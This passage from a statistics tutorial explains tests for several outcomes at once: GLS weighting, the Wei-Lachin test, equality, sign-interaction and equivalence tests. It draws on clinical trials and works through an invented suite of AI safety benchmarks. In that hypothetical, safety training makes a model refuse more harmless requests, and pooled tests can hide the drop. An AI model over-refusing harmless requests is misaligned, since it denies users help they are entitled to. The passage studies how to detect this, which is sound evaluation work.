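| Outcomes that improve | Power, independent outcomes | Power, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 99% | 81% |
| 3 of 4 | 91% | 60% |
| 2 of 4 | 64% | 35% |
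| 1 of 4 | 26% | 15% |

### How an outcome can get a negative weight

The generalised least squares (GLS) test keeps the assumption of a common effect but gives the outcomes different weights:

t_GLS = (w₁t₁ + … + w_Kt_K) / √(w₁ + … + w_K)

The weight wₖ is the sum of row k of R⁻¹, the inverse of the correlation matrix. These weights give the most precise estimate of λ when the outcomes share a common effect and the analyst knows R. An outcome highly correlated with the others adds little information, so it usually gets a low weight.

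That weight can even be negative. Suppose outcome A has a correlation of 0.7 with both B and C, while B and C have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The most precise weighted sum is one that has the same covariance with every outcome, and the weights −2, 3 and 3 satisfy this condition:

- Outcome A: −2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.2
- Outcome B: 0.7 × (−2) + 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2
- Outcome C: 0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 + 3 = 2.2

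If the true effect is the same on all three outcomes, subtracting some of A makes sense. Any amount by which A exceeds B and C must be noise, and noise that raises A tends to raise B and C as well, so the subtraction removes part of this shared noise. The variance of the estimate falls to 0.55 times that of a single outcome, compared with 0.69 for the plain average.

If the effects differ, however, the negative weight can produce absurd results. With t-values of 3, 1 and 1, the weighted sum is −6 + 3 + 3 = 0, so the GLS test gives no evidence of benefit, while the OLS value is 2.01. With t-values of −4.5, −0.5 and −0.5, every outcome has become worse and the OLS value is −2.21, yet the GLS value is +2.02, which would count as significant benefit.

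Tamhane and Dmitrienko recommend the OLS test for trials, partly for this reason. *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* (Montgomery and Mahnken, 2020) mentions that the GLS test also has a false positive rate far above its nominal rate under various patterns of correlation.

### The Wei-Lachin test

In 1984, Wei and Lachin proposed a global test that does not assume equal effects. *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes* (Lachin, 2014) explains that the test targets the one-directional alternative of benefit on at least one outcome and harm on none.

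The test adds up the effects and divides the total by its standard error. It has three versions, which differ in the units of the effects.

- The raw-scale version adds the effects in their original units, Z = Σδ̂ₖ / √(sum of all entries of V). It suits outcomes that share a unit, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure.
- The standardised version adds the standardised effects, so a change of units has no influence on the result.
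- The z-based version adds the z-values, Z = Σzₖ / √(sum of all correlations between the estimates, including the ones on the diagonal). It can combine averages, proportions and times to an event.

When both groups in a trial are the same size and no measurements are missing, the standardised and z-based versions give the same result. In large samples they also have the same formula as O'Brien's OLS test. O'Brien derived the equal weights from a common effect, whereas their justification in the Wei-Lachin test is a worst-case argument.

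An analyst who knew the true effects could calculate the weights that give the test the most power. The best weights for a treatment that mainly reduces pain differ from those for one that mainly improves mobility. Since nobody knows the true pattern of effects, any choice of weights risks losing power. Lachin, citing proofs by Frick, describes the equal-weights test as maximin efficient, meaning that it minimises the largest possible loss of power.

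A simple version of the argument assumes that no true effect is negative and that the effects add up to a fixed total, which could be divided among the outcomes in any way. With unequal weights, the worst case is that the whole benefit falls on the outcome with the smallest weight. Rescaling the weights so that the smallest is 1 does not change the test. The expected weighted sum in the worst case then equals the total benefit, as it would if every weight were 1. The extra weight on the other outcomes does not raise the expected sum in this case, and it normally adds noise.

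The exception is an outcome whose extra weight would cancel noise in the others. Frick's condition rules this out by requiring that no row of the covariance matrix has a negative sum:

Vₖ₁ + Vₖ₂ + … + Vₖ_K ≥ 0 for every k

This always holds when the estimates are independent or positively correlated. It can fail when the estimates have strong negative correlations and unequal variances. For example, if two estimates have variances of 1 and 9 and a covariance of −1.5, the first row of their covariance matrix adds up to −0.5. Their sum has a variance of 7, but raising the weight on the first estimate from 1 to 1.5 reduces the variance to 6.75. Lachin recommends a weighted version of the test for such cases and describes how to compute the weights.

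Frick's condition depends only on the noise in the estimates, so it can hold even when a treatment does harm. It holds in the invented suite because the estimates are independent, which makes each row sum a squared standard error.

The worst loss can still be large even when it has been minimised. If an intervention improves only one of four independent metrics, and that metric has an expected z-value of 3, the pooled test has an expected z-value of 1.5. The developer would need four times as many items on every benchmark to raise it to 3.

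### How much pooling saves

Lachin compares sample sizes for a trial with two outcomes that have equal variances, the same standardised effect and a correlation of 0.5. The pooled test uses a one-sided threshold of 0.05, while two separate tests use 0.025 each to allow for multiple testing. To reach 90% power, the pooled test needs 39% fewer patients than the separate tests and 32% fewer than a T² test.

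The required sample is 64% larger for two reasons. Averaging two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a quarter, so a test of one outcome alone needs 1.33 times the sample. The stricter threshold multiplies this by 1.23. The factor of 1.33 would be 2 if the outcomes were independent and close to 1 if they were nearly identical.

This comparison favours pooling because it requires each separate test to have 90% power. If the trial succeeds when either test is significant, the separate tests need only about 16% more patients than the pooled test. The comparison also assumes that both outcomes improve equally. If only one improves, the pooled test needs about 2.4 times as many patients as the separate tests.

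Pooling can also detect effects that a cruder summary misses. Lachin reanalysed data from a diabetes prevention trial that compared lifestyle changes with the drug metformin, using 1,128 participants who did not have metabolic syndrome at the start. A person has this syndrome if they meet at least three of five criteria, including a large waist and high blood pressure. After three years, 18.2% of the lifestyle group and 20.1% of the metformin group had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.22). But a Wei-Lachin test of the six underlying measurements gave a Z of about 3.5, with p below 0.001 on both the raw scale and the z-based scale.

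The composite discards information twice, first by turning each measurement into a yes or no and then by counting the criteria. Lachin's test of the yes-or-no criteria themselves gave a Z between 2.2 and 2.4, so the first step accounts for part of the loss. Average blood glucose was slightly worse in the lifestyle group, at 104 mg/dL compared with 103, but chance could easily explain the difference. Lachin therefore considered the data consistent with benefit on some outcomes and harm on none.

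### Two trials that pooled their outcomes

Zwingers's *Multivariate Analysis of treatment in Multiple Sclerosis using the Wei-Lachin procedure* describes a trial with five equally important outcomes. Three were scales for disability, walking and neurological status. The other two were the number of attacks that required steroids and the time until the first such attack. The analysts chose a one-directional test because there was no accepted way to combine the outcomes into a single score, and because it was a medical requirement that no outcome be worse with the drug.

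The five effects, each measured as a Mann-Whitney difference, ranged from 0.21 for walking to 0.44 for the time to the first treated attack. The pooled difference was 0.294 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42, p < 0.0001). This corresponds to a 65% chance that a treated patient does better than a control patient, slightly above the usual threshold for a medium advantage.

If the analysts had tested the outcomes separately and divided the significance threshold by five, only the two measures of attacks would have been significant. The pooled test supports a stronger overall conclusion, but it did not check the requirement that no outcome be worse. The five separate results provide evidence that this requirement was met, since each interval is entirely above zero.

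The NINDS rt-PA Stroke Study Group had already used a global test in one of the best-known stroke trials, reported in *Tissue Plasminogen Activator for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (1995). The trial tested a drug that dissolves blood clots. Its main part had 333 patients and used four measures of recovery after three months. On each measure, the researchers counted the patients with little or no remaining disability.

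| Measure | Good outcome, drug | Good outcome, placebo | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barthel index (daily activities) | 50% | 38% | 1.6 | 0.026 |
| Modified Rankin scale (overall function) | 39% | 26% | 1.7 | 0.019 |
| Glasgow outcome scale (overall function) | 44% | 32% | 1.6 | 0.025 |
| NIHSS (neurological deficits) | 31% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.033 |
| All four pooled | – | – | 1.7 | 0.008 |

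None of the four p-values is below the threshold of 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four), but the pooled result is clearly significant. The researchers planned to examine the individual measures only if the pooled test was significant. They also wanted all four measures to show similar results, and the measures did.

The drug's main danger was bleeding in the brain. Across both parts of the trial, 6.4% of treated patients had a brain haemorrhage with symptoms within 36 hours, compared with 0.6% of placebo patients. The researchers monitored haemorrhages separately rather than including them as a fifth outcome in the pooled test. Severe haemorrhages could still affect the pooled result, because patients who died received the worst possible score on all four measures.

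A later trial of the same drug, *Thrombolysis with alteplase 3 to 4.5 hours after acute ischemic stroke*, used the modified Rankin scale alone as its primary outcome. The pooled analysis of four scales became a secondary outcome, and it also favoured the drug.

### A significant benefit with a metric that got worse

In the invented suite, the z-values are 5.90, 3.46, 1.64 and −3.78. Their sum is 7.22, with a standard error of 2 because the four estimates are independent. The z-based Wei-Lachin statistic is therefore 7.22/2 = 3.61. The other two versions of the test also give strong evidence of benefit.

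| Version | Sum of effects | Standard error of the sum | Z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scale | 19 points | 3.96 points | 4.79 | 0.0000008 |
| Standardised (baseline SDs) | 0.336 | 0.089 | 3.79 | 0.00008 |
| z-based | 7.22 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.00015 |

Yet the model clearly became worse at answering harmless requests. The arithmetic is correct, and the null hypothesis that the intervention has no effect on any metric is false. But rejecting it does not establish the one-directional alternative, because the test can also reject the null hypothesis when effects are mixed, and mixed effects fit neither hypothesis.

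With two independent metrics, the z-based test rejects at the 5% level whenever the two z-values add up to at least 1.645 × √2, or 2.33. It therefore rejects for +2 and +1, but also for +5 and −2. Lachin acknowledges that the rejection region extends beyond the one-directional alternative. The defence is that mixed results like +5 and −2 have a negligible probability in large samples if the treatment truly improves both outcomes by similar amounts. If the treatment improves one outcome and worsens the other, larger samples make the problem worse. Four times as many items would turn +5 and −2 into about +10 and −4, doubling the pooled value.

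Suppose 70 harmless requests in the invented suite had gone from good to bad instead of 35. The score on that metric would have dropped from 90% to 78%, with a z-value of −7.03, but the pooled value would still have been 1.98, which is significant at a one-sided threshold of 0.025.

A significant result supports a claim about a weighted sum of the effects. The raw-scale version is the same as the earlier test of the average score. The z-based version divides each effect by its standard error, so precisely measured metrics get more weight.

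Those weights are fairly even in a trial, because the same patients usually provide every outcome, but in a benchmark suite they depend on how many items each benchmark has. If the harmless-request benchmark had 2,000 items instead of 500, with the same pass rates and proportions of changed items, it would give stronger evidence of the same harm, with a z-value of −7.56. The pooled value would drop from 3.61 to 1.72, weakening the case for overall benefit. But the raw-scale value would rise from 4.79 to 5.0, strengthening that case, because the average effect would be the same and the estimate more precise.

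Some one-sided tests give no weight to harm. Tamhane and Logan describe an approximate likelihood ratio test that, for independent metrics, sums the squares of the positive z-values and counts negative ones as zero. For the invented suite, the total stays at about 49 no matter how far the score on harmless requests falls. With highly correlated outcomes, likelihood ratio tests can indicate benefit when every estimated effect is negative. Tamhane and Logan advise against these tests if several outcomes show moderate harm or a few show severe harm.

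Lachin objects that analysts should choose their test before seeing the data, and that checking the signs first would inflate the false positive rate. This is a good reason not to switch tests after seeing the results, but a weaker argument against a veto the analyst wrote down in advance, because a rule that only blocks claims of benefit cannot increase the number of false claims of benefit.

Montgomery and Mahnken offer a test for researchers who expect effects in both directions. The researcher predicts the sign of each effect, and the test counts the correct predictions, giving less weight to outcomes that are correlated with others. A developer who predicted three gains and a loss on harmless requests would have been right about all four. With independent metrics, guessing would get all four right one time in 16, so p is 0.06 despite the very large z-values. A significant result would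 show that the developer understands what the intervention does, but not that the intervention is beneficial.

The best defence of the Wei-Lachin test is that it was designed for cases where harm on any of the pooled outcomes is implausible in advance. If prior knowledge rules out such harm, only the null hypothesis and the one-directional alternative remain, so rejecting the null establishes the alternative. The stroke trial came close to this situation. Its four scales all measured recovery, so a drug that improved one was unlikely to worsen another, and the researchers tracked the harm they feared most separately.

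Lachin's opening example, a study of diabetes drugs, fits this defence less well. The pooled outcomes would be lasting control of blood glucose, absence of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose) and lower body weight. Insulin lowers blood glucose but can cause hypoglycaemia and weight gain, so mixed effects are quite plausible. Safety suites often have the same problem by design. Developers include harmless requests because they suspect over-refusal, and they cannot assume that harm is implausible on a metric they chose to detect an expected harm.

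## Testing whether the effect is the same on every metric

A pooled test gives one answer for a whole suite, and that answer describes the individual metrics well only if their effects are similar. An equality test checks this directly. Its null hypothesis is

ψ₁ = ψ₂ = … = ψ_K

where ψₖ is the standardised effect on metric k.

### The scaled marginal model

Roy, Lin and Ryan (2003), in *Scaled marginal models for multiple continuous outcomes*, developed an equality test for a study of women with HIV. They wanted to know whether highly active antiretroviral therapy, a drug combination that suppresses the virus, affects different aspects of cognition to the same degree. If it does, one number describes the treatment effect, and testing that number has more power than testing several jointly.

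Their model divides each outcome by its own standard deviation. Let Yᵢₖ be the score of patient i on outcome k, and let Tᵢ be 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Leaving out other patient characteristics, such as age, the general model is

Yᵢₖ / σₖ = aₖ + λₖTᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here aₖ is the average untreated score in SD units, λₖ is the standardised effect, and eᵢₖ is a residual with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit σₖ is the SD of the residuals, so it differs slightly from the baseline SD used for the invented suite. The restricted model replaces the effects λ₁, …, λ_K with a common effect, λ.

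To fit the model, the analyst solves estimating equations, which set sums computed from the data equal to the values they should have on average. In a simple version there are three kinds:

- Σᵢ eᵢₖ = 0 for each outcome, which determines aₖ.
- Σᵢ Tᵢeᵢₖ = 0 for each outcome, which determines λₖ. The restricted model needs only the total over all outcomes to be zero, Σₖ Σᵢ Tᵢeᵢₖ = 0, and this determines λ.
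- Σᵢ (eᵢₖ² − 1) = 0 for each outcome, which determines σₖ.

The estimated effects and SDs depend on each other, so the analyst starts with a guess for each σₖ, estimates the effects, updates the SDs, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Standard regression software can do each step.

None of these equations contains the correlation between outcomes, such as the tendency of patients with good memory scores to have good attention scores too. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are correlated, so the equations balance at the right values, on average, for any pattern of correlation. The correlation does affect how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. The analyst estimates that variation by multiplying each patient's residuals on different outcomes and averaging the products over patients. A good guess about the correlation can make the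 estimates more precise, and guessing wrong does not bias them in large samples. Roy and colleagues found that their estimators generally lose little precision compared with maximum likelihood, which uses a full model of the data.

Earlier models relied more heavily on the correlations. In a latent-variable model, treatment changes a hidden trait, such as general cognitive ability, and each outcome reflects that trait with its own strength, bₖ. The treatment effect on outcome k is then proportional to bₖ, and the covariance between outcomes j and k is proportional to bⱼbₖ. Because the effects and covariances depend on the same strengths, a wrong assumption about the covariances can distort the estimated effects. Scaled linear mixed models also estimate separate effects or a common effect in SD units, but they model the correlation with random terms shared by a patient's outcomes. If those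 terms describe the correlation badly, the estimated SDs and the effects measured in them can be wrong.

The scaled marginal model comes with a score test of equality, for which the analyst fits only the restricted model. The test then checks whether the residuals of treated patients balance on each outcome separately:

Uₖ = Σᵢ Tᵢêᵢₖ

where êᵢₖ is the residual from the restricted fit. A positive Uₖ means that treated patients did better on outcome k than the common effect predicts. Fitting λ forces the K values of Uₖ to add up to zero, so only K − 1 of them can vary freely. The test statistic is

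S = U′W⁻¹U

where U lists any K − 1 of the values and W is their estimated covariance matrix. If the effects are equal, S follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples.

In a small study, the equality test can detect only large differences between effects. Suppose 125 patients take three cognitive tests, so the equality test has two degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 5.99. If half of the patients were on the therapy, each standardised effect would have a standard error of about 0.18. For two cognitive tests with a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their effects would have the same standard error. The true effects would then have to differ by about half an SD for a direct comparison to have 80% power.

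### A nonparametric version

Kennedy and colleagues test the same hypothesis without assuming a particular model for the outcomes. Their statistic compares neighbouring effects in the list, ψ̂₁ − ψ̂₂, ψ̂₂ − ψ̂₃ and so on. If D is the column of these K − 1 differences and V_D is its estimated covariance matrix, the statistic is

T = D′V_D⁻¹D

and the threshold again comes from the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The order of the outcomes makes no difference, because the neighbouring differences determine all the others. The covariance matrix also allows for the fact that the SDs are estimates.

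In Kennedy and colleagues' health-worker trial, only smoking clearly improved, and the test rejected equal effects across outcomes (p = 0.031). Each patient had chosen one outcome to focus on before the trial, and the average effect on the chosen outcomes was 0.1 SD, which was statistically significant. They point out that much of this effect came from smoking, and they recommend presenting such summaries together with the separate effects.

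Their simulations show that the test needs a fairly large sample. The simulated data were observational, so the analyst had to adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients. With four outcomes, equal true effects and correct adjustments, the test wrongly rejected equality in 11.4% of simulations with 200 patients, 5.8% with 1,000 and 5.5% with 5,000, against a target of 5%. When both models used for the adjustment were wrong, the false rejection rate rose from 56% with 200 patients to 100% with 5,000, because larger samples gave a more precise estimate of the same bias. A developer who runs the same items before and after training avoids this source of bias.

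### Cochran's Q on the invented suite

If the estimates are independent and the SDs are treated as known, the nonparametric statistic reduces to Cochran's Q, a test that researchers commonly use to check whether several studies found the same effect. The analyst weights each standardised effect by its precision, computes a weighted average, and measures how far the effects lie from it:

wₖ = 1 / (standard error of ψ̂ₖ)²

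λ̂ = Σwₖψ̂ₖ / Σwₖ

Q = Σwₖ(ψ̂ₖ − λ̂)²

With baseline SDs as the unit, the invented suite gives λ̂ = 0.059.

| Metric | Standardised effect | Standard error | Share of weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | 0.262 | 0.044 | 17% | 20.9 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.200 | 0.058 | 10% | 6.0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.025 | 55% | 0.5 |
| Answering harmless requests | −0.167 | 0.044 | 18% | 26.2 |

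Q is 53.6, far above the 5% threshold of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the effects are equal. The largest contribution comes from harmless requests, the metric that fell. Truthfulness contributes almost nothing because it has more than half of the weight, which keeps the average close to its own effect.

Hotelling's T-squared for this suite was about 64. It is exactly the sum of Q, which was about 54, and the squared z-value of the weighted average, which was 10.2. Most of the evidence that the intervention had an effect is therefore evidence that its effect differed across metrics.

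The calculation treats the baseline SDs as known, although they are estimated from the same items as the effects. Allowing for their uncertainty lowers Q only from 53.6 to 52.6. The adjustment can matter more in small samples, where the chi-squared threshold is also less reliable.

The choice of scale also makes little difference to this result, with Q at 59.6 in percentage points and 51.0 in log odds. The scale matters much more when harmless requests and truthfulness are excluded. The two remaining metrics, harmful-request refusal and jailbreak resistance, gained 12 and 10 points, and a test of whether these gains are equal gives p = 0.57 in percentage points, 0.40 in baseline SDs and 0.11 in log odds. When truthfulness is added back, so that the test covers all three metrics that rose, the evidence that the gains differ is again clear (Q = 21.8 in baseline SDs on two degrees of freedom,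 p = 0.00002).

Bodner (2018), in *Estimating and Testing for Differential Treatment Effects on Outcomes*, warns that tests on unstandardised data can perform poorly when the goal is to compare standardised effects. Bodner adds that if the theory behind a treatment predicts a larger effect on one outcome than on another, finding that difference supports the theory. For instance, a developer who trains a model on jailbreaks would expect jailbreak resistance to rise more than truthfulness. Equal gains on both might mean the training worked in an unintended way.

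### Differences of size and differences of sign

If a test rejects equality, the intervention may help some metrics more than others, or it may help some and harm others. Statisticians call a difference only in size a quantitative interaction and a difference in sign a qualitative one. The terms come from trials that compare a treatment's effects in different groups of patients. In those trials a change of sign usually matters more, because it means that some patients should not get the treatment.

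Gail and Simon published the best-known test for differences of sign in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no two effects have opposite signs, so either all of them are at least zero or all of them are at most zero. The analyst adds up the squared z-values separately for the positive and negative estimates:

Q⁺ = sum of zₖ² over metrics with positive estimates

Q⁻ = sum of zₖ² over metrics with negative estimates

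The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only if there is strong evidence of both benefit on some metrics and harm on others. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*, interpret it geometrically as the squared distance, measured in standard errors, from the estimates to the nearest set of effects without opposite signs. In the invented suite, that set has the same three gains, with the negative effect on harmless requests raised to zero.

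The threshold has to hold for every set of effects that satisfies the null hypothesis. The worst case is one very large benefit and K − 1 effects of exactly zero. Each of those K − 1 estimates then has an even chance of being negative, so the number of negative estimates follows the distribution of heads in K − 1 coin tosses. If h of them are negative, Q⁻ follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. The p-value for an observed statistic t, in the form that SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives, averages over these possibilities:

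p = Σ P(h heads in K − 1 tosses) × P(χ²ₕ > t), for h from 1 to K − 1

For four metrics, the 5% threshold is about 5.43. If only one metric falls, its z-value must be below −2.33, and the combined evidence of benefit on the others must also pass the threshold. With two metrics, one z-value must be above 1.645 and the other below −1.645.

In the invented suite, Q⁺ is 49.5 and Q⁻ is 14.3. The test statistic is the smaller of the two, 14.3, and the p-value is about 0.0007, so the mixed signs are very unlikely to be due to chance. The test requires independent estimates. Patient subgroups provide these because each patient belongs to only one, and benchmarks with separate items can too, but several outcomes measured on the same patients do not. The test does not require choosing a scale, because it uses only z-values and their signs.

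A breast cancer trial that Gail and Simon analysed shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. The trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus the drug tamoxifen, and the textbook chapter *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* reanalyses the data. In three of four subgroups, the share of patients who were disease-free after three years was 5 to 15 percentage points higher with tamoxifen. In the fourth, women under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptor, it was 16 points lower. The equality test gives p = 0.0096, but the Gail-Simon test gives p = 0.088. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies a newer test for opposite signs to the same data and gets p = 0.040, so whether the evidence for opposite signs is significant at the 5% level depends on the choice of test.

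Low power is the main weakness of the Gail-Simon test. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, consider a trial in ten hospitals with 80% power to detect the average effect. The treatment's benefit is 1.5 times the average in eight hospitals, and in the other two the treatment does as much harm as the average benefit. The Gail-Simon test then has at most a 35% chance of detecting that the effects differ in sign, because the evidence of harm comes from only a fifth of the patients. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) also found much lower power to detect differences in sign than differences in size.

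Developers may also want to claim that an intervention works on one metric and has no effect on another. Hudson and Shojaie show that the usual likelihood ratio approach can never establish this, because no finite amount of data can prove that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing instead whether the larger effect is at least some chosen multiple of the smaller one, such as five times.

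### Too few items and too many

A non-significant equality test often reflects a lack of data. Hedges and Schauer, in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, show that a test of whether two studies have the same effect has less power than either study's own test for an effect. The difference between two equally precise independent estimates has a standard error 1.41 times that of each estimate, and the difference between two benefits is often smaller than either benefit.

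The textbook chapter gives an example from a trial of vitamin D for pregnant women, which measured calcium in their babies' blood. The supplement raised calcium by 0.105 in bottle-fed babies (p = 0.0002) and by 0.037 in breast-fed babies (p = 0.44). The test for a difference between these two effects gives p = 0.22, so the trial doesn't show that only bottle-fed babies benefit. It doesn't show that the benefits are equal either, because the 95% interval for the extra benefit in bottle-fed babies runs from −0.041 to 0.177, which includes both no difference and a difference larger than either estimated effect.

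The comparison of harmful-request refusal and jailbreak resistance in the invented suite is similarly uncertain. Refusal improved by 0.06 SDs more than jailbreak resistance, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.20, which is compatible with equal true gains or a much larger gain in refusal.

Very large benchmarks create the opposite problem, because a test can detect differences too small to matter. Suppose two metrics start at 50% and truly gain 10 and 11 points, and that changes on individual items are as variable as the initial scores. With 300 items per benchmark, the estimated difference between the gains has a standard error of about 4 points, so a test will rarely detect the one-point difference. With 20,000 items, the standard error is half a point and the test rejects equality about half the time. With 80,000, it rejects about 98% of the time. Few developers would choose a different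 intervention because of a one-point difference.

Boos and colleagues raised this objection to equality tests in large trials and proposed measuring the differences relative to the average effect. Their interaction magnitude is

IM = SD of the true effects / |average effect|

and the analyst estimates the numerator by subtracting sampling noise from the observed variation. If the effects followed a normal distribution around a positive average, an IM of 0.5 would mean that about 2% were negative, and an IM of 1 would mean about 16%. They suggest treating values above 0.5 as important. The invented suite has an estimated IM of 2.2 in baseline SDs, so its effects vary more than twice as much as their average.

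The measure needs its own margin of error. In a psoriasis trial at nine centres, Boos and colleagues estimated an IM of 0.84, but the lower 95% confidence bound was only 0.11. The differences may therefore have been too small to matter, even though a test had rejected equality (p = 0.033). The measure also becomes unstable when the average effect is near zero.

### Testing whether effects are nearly equal

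A developer who wants to claim equal improvement should have to provide evidence for it. An equivalence test does this by making a meaningful difference the null hypothesis. The developer first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the largest difference between two effects that would be too small to matter. The hypotheses are

null: |ψⱼ − ψₖ| ≥ Δ for at least one pair of metrics

alternative: |ψⱼ − ψₖ| < Δ for every pair

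For a single pair, the standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +Δ or more and the other to rule out a difference of −Δ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject their null hypotheses when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the two tests need no correction because a difference cannot be both at least +Δ and at most −Δ, so at most one of the null hypotheses can be true.

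*Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) considers several quantities at once and requires each to lie within its margins. When comparing effects across a suite, these quantities are the differences between pairs of metrics, so four metrics give six differences. Every pair must pass, and this needs no correction either. If some pair truly differs by Δ or more, a false claim of near-equality can occur only if that pair passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But each extra metric adds pairs that can fail, even if all the true effects are equal.

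Suppose the developer chooses a margin of 0.1 baseline SDs. The 90% interval for the difference between the gains in harmful-request refusal and jailbreak resistance runs from −0.06 to 0.18. The interval extends beyond the margin, so the two gains do not pass the equivalence test. It also includes zero, so the data do not show that the gains differ. If the true gains were identical, the developer would need about 4.5 times as many items on both benchmarks, or roughly 1,800 refusal items and 1,400 jailbreak items, to have an 80% chance of passing.

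The smallest equivalence margin that the data would support is 0.18 SDs for refusal and jailbreak resistance, almost as large as the whole jailbreak gain. For all four metrics it is 0.53 SDs, about twice the largest gain. Choosing a margin after seeing the results can make an ordinary equivalence test misleading. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for that situation and plots the smallest supported margin at each significance level, so readers can apply their own standard.

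Because the margin is measured in baseline SDs, it allows different percentage-point differences on different metrics. A margin of 0.1 SDs is 5 percentage points for a metric that starts at 50%, but only 1 point for one that starts at 99%. Effects can also be nearly equal without all being beneficial. For example, effects of −0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 all lie within 0.1 of one another, but the first is harmful.

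### Choosing a pooled test after testing for equality

Roy and colleagues intended the equality test as a step towards a pooled test. If the therapy affects all the outcomes equally, the analyst can test the common effect. Wang, Cook and colleagues take a similar approach in *Causal Inference and Evidence Synthesis for Semi-continuous Exposures with Multiple Outcomes* (2025), with data on 2,090 mothers and children from five cohorts. They examine how alcohol during pregnancy affects children's executive function, mathematics, and learning and memory. They test whether the effects are equal across these abilities and across cohorts, and use the results to decide where to combine estimates.

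This procedure is partly circular. A global test's null hypothesis is that every effect is zero, which implies that the effects are equal, so rejecting equality already contradicts that null hypothesis. Failing to reject equality gives no new reason to trust the global test's p-value, which is valid under the null hypothesis anyway. Equality matters for the power of the pooled test and for what its result means on each metric.

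Using the result of the equality test to choose the next test can also raise the false positive rate. Suppose an intervention has no effect on four independent metrics that are measured equally precisely. The developer tests equality at the 5% level, then tests the average effect if equality is not rejected and uses T² if it is, both at the 5% level. Equality is not rejected in 95% of cases, and the test of the average effect gives a false positive in 5% of these, or 4.75% of all cases. In the other 5% of cases, Q is large by chance. Because T² includes Q, it exceeds its threshold in about two thirds of these cases, which adds about 3.3 percentage points. The total false positive rate is about 8%, although each test has a 5% rate on its own.

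Suites with few items are the most likely to pass the equality check. If every benchmark in the invented suite had a seventh as many items, with the same pass rates and the same proportions of changed items, Q would fall from 53.6 to 7.65. That is just below the threshold of 7.81, so the developer would go on to assume a common effect. The share of harmless requests the model answers correctly would still fall by 5 percentage points, but the developer would no longer have a statistical reason not to average that loss with the gains.

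Adding a Gail-Simon test does not solve this. Boos and colleagues describe what is likely to happen in a trial whose effects really do have opposite signs. The equality test rejects, so the researchers use the Gail-Simon test to see whether the differences are important. Because that test has low power, it does not reject, and they conclude that the differences are unimportant. In the smaller version of the suite, the Gail-Simon statistic would be 2.0, well below the critical value of 5.43.

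It is safer to choose the pooled test before seeing the results, based on what the metrics measure, and to report the separate effects whatever the equality test finds. If a developer wants the data to decide whether a common effect is a fair description, an equivalence test is better than the equality test. Under an equivalence test, cutting the suite to a seventh of its size would raise the smallest supported margin from 0.53 to 0.70 SDs, so less data would make equal improvement harder to claim.

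## Requiring improvement on every metric, or harm on none

The pooled test showed a significant overall benefit in the invented suite, even though the model got worse at answering harmless requests. A developer can avoid this by requiring evidence of improvement on each metric separately.

### Passing every test

The intersection-union test uses the ordinary one-sided test for each metric. Its null hypothesis is

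δₖ ≤ 0 for at least one k

and the developer rejects it only if every z-value exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold. The overall p-value is therefore the largest of the individual p-values. Tamhane and Logan credit the procedure to Laska and Meisner, who called it the MIN test because the smallest test statistic decides the result.

The test needs no correction for multiple testing because every metric must pass, as in the equivalence test across several pairs of metrics. If the intervention does not improve truthfulness, for example, a false claim of improvement on every metric requires a false positive on truthfulness. That happens at most 5% of the time, whether or not the estimates are correlated. The error rate reaches 5% when one effect is exactly zero and the others are so large that they are certain to pass.

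In the invented suite, harmful-request refusal (z = 5.90) and jailbreak resistance (z = 3.46) pass. Truthfulness (z = 1.64) falls just below the cutoff of 1.645, and harmless requests (z = −3.78) fall far below it. Truthfulness would have passed if one more of its 800 items had gone from bad to good. At the FDA's usual one-sided threshold of 0.025, it would have needed four more.

### Proposals to relax the threshold

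The test is extremely strict when an intervention does nothing. Four independent metrics with no true effect would all pass only about six times in a million. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) raised this point with the FDA in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*. If a drug affects neither of two independent outcomes, it passes both tests at the 0.025 level with probability 0.0006. Testing each outcome at √0.025, or about 0.158, would keep the chance of such a drug passing both at 2.5% and give much more power.

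But this calculation assumes that the drug affects neither outcome. If it has a large effect on one and none on the other, it passes both of the relaxed tests about 16% of the time. With more metrics, the relaxed thresholds become absurdly lenient. A developer with four independent metrics could test each at the 47% level, and a useless intervention would still have only a 5% chance of passing all four. An estimate 0.07 standard errors above zero would then count as evidence of improvement. With ten metrics the level would be 74%, and even some negative estimates would pass. Niehaus and colleagues accept that the full threshold is right if the goal is assurance about each outcome.

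Tamhane and Logan describe another proposal, which gains power by counting a treatment as a failure only if it improves no outcome. This leaves out treatments that improve only some outcomes, and such mixed results are the main concern for safety training.

### The FDA's rules on co-primary outcomes

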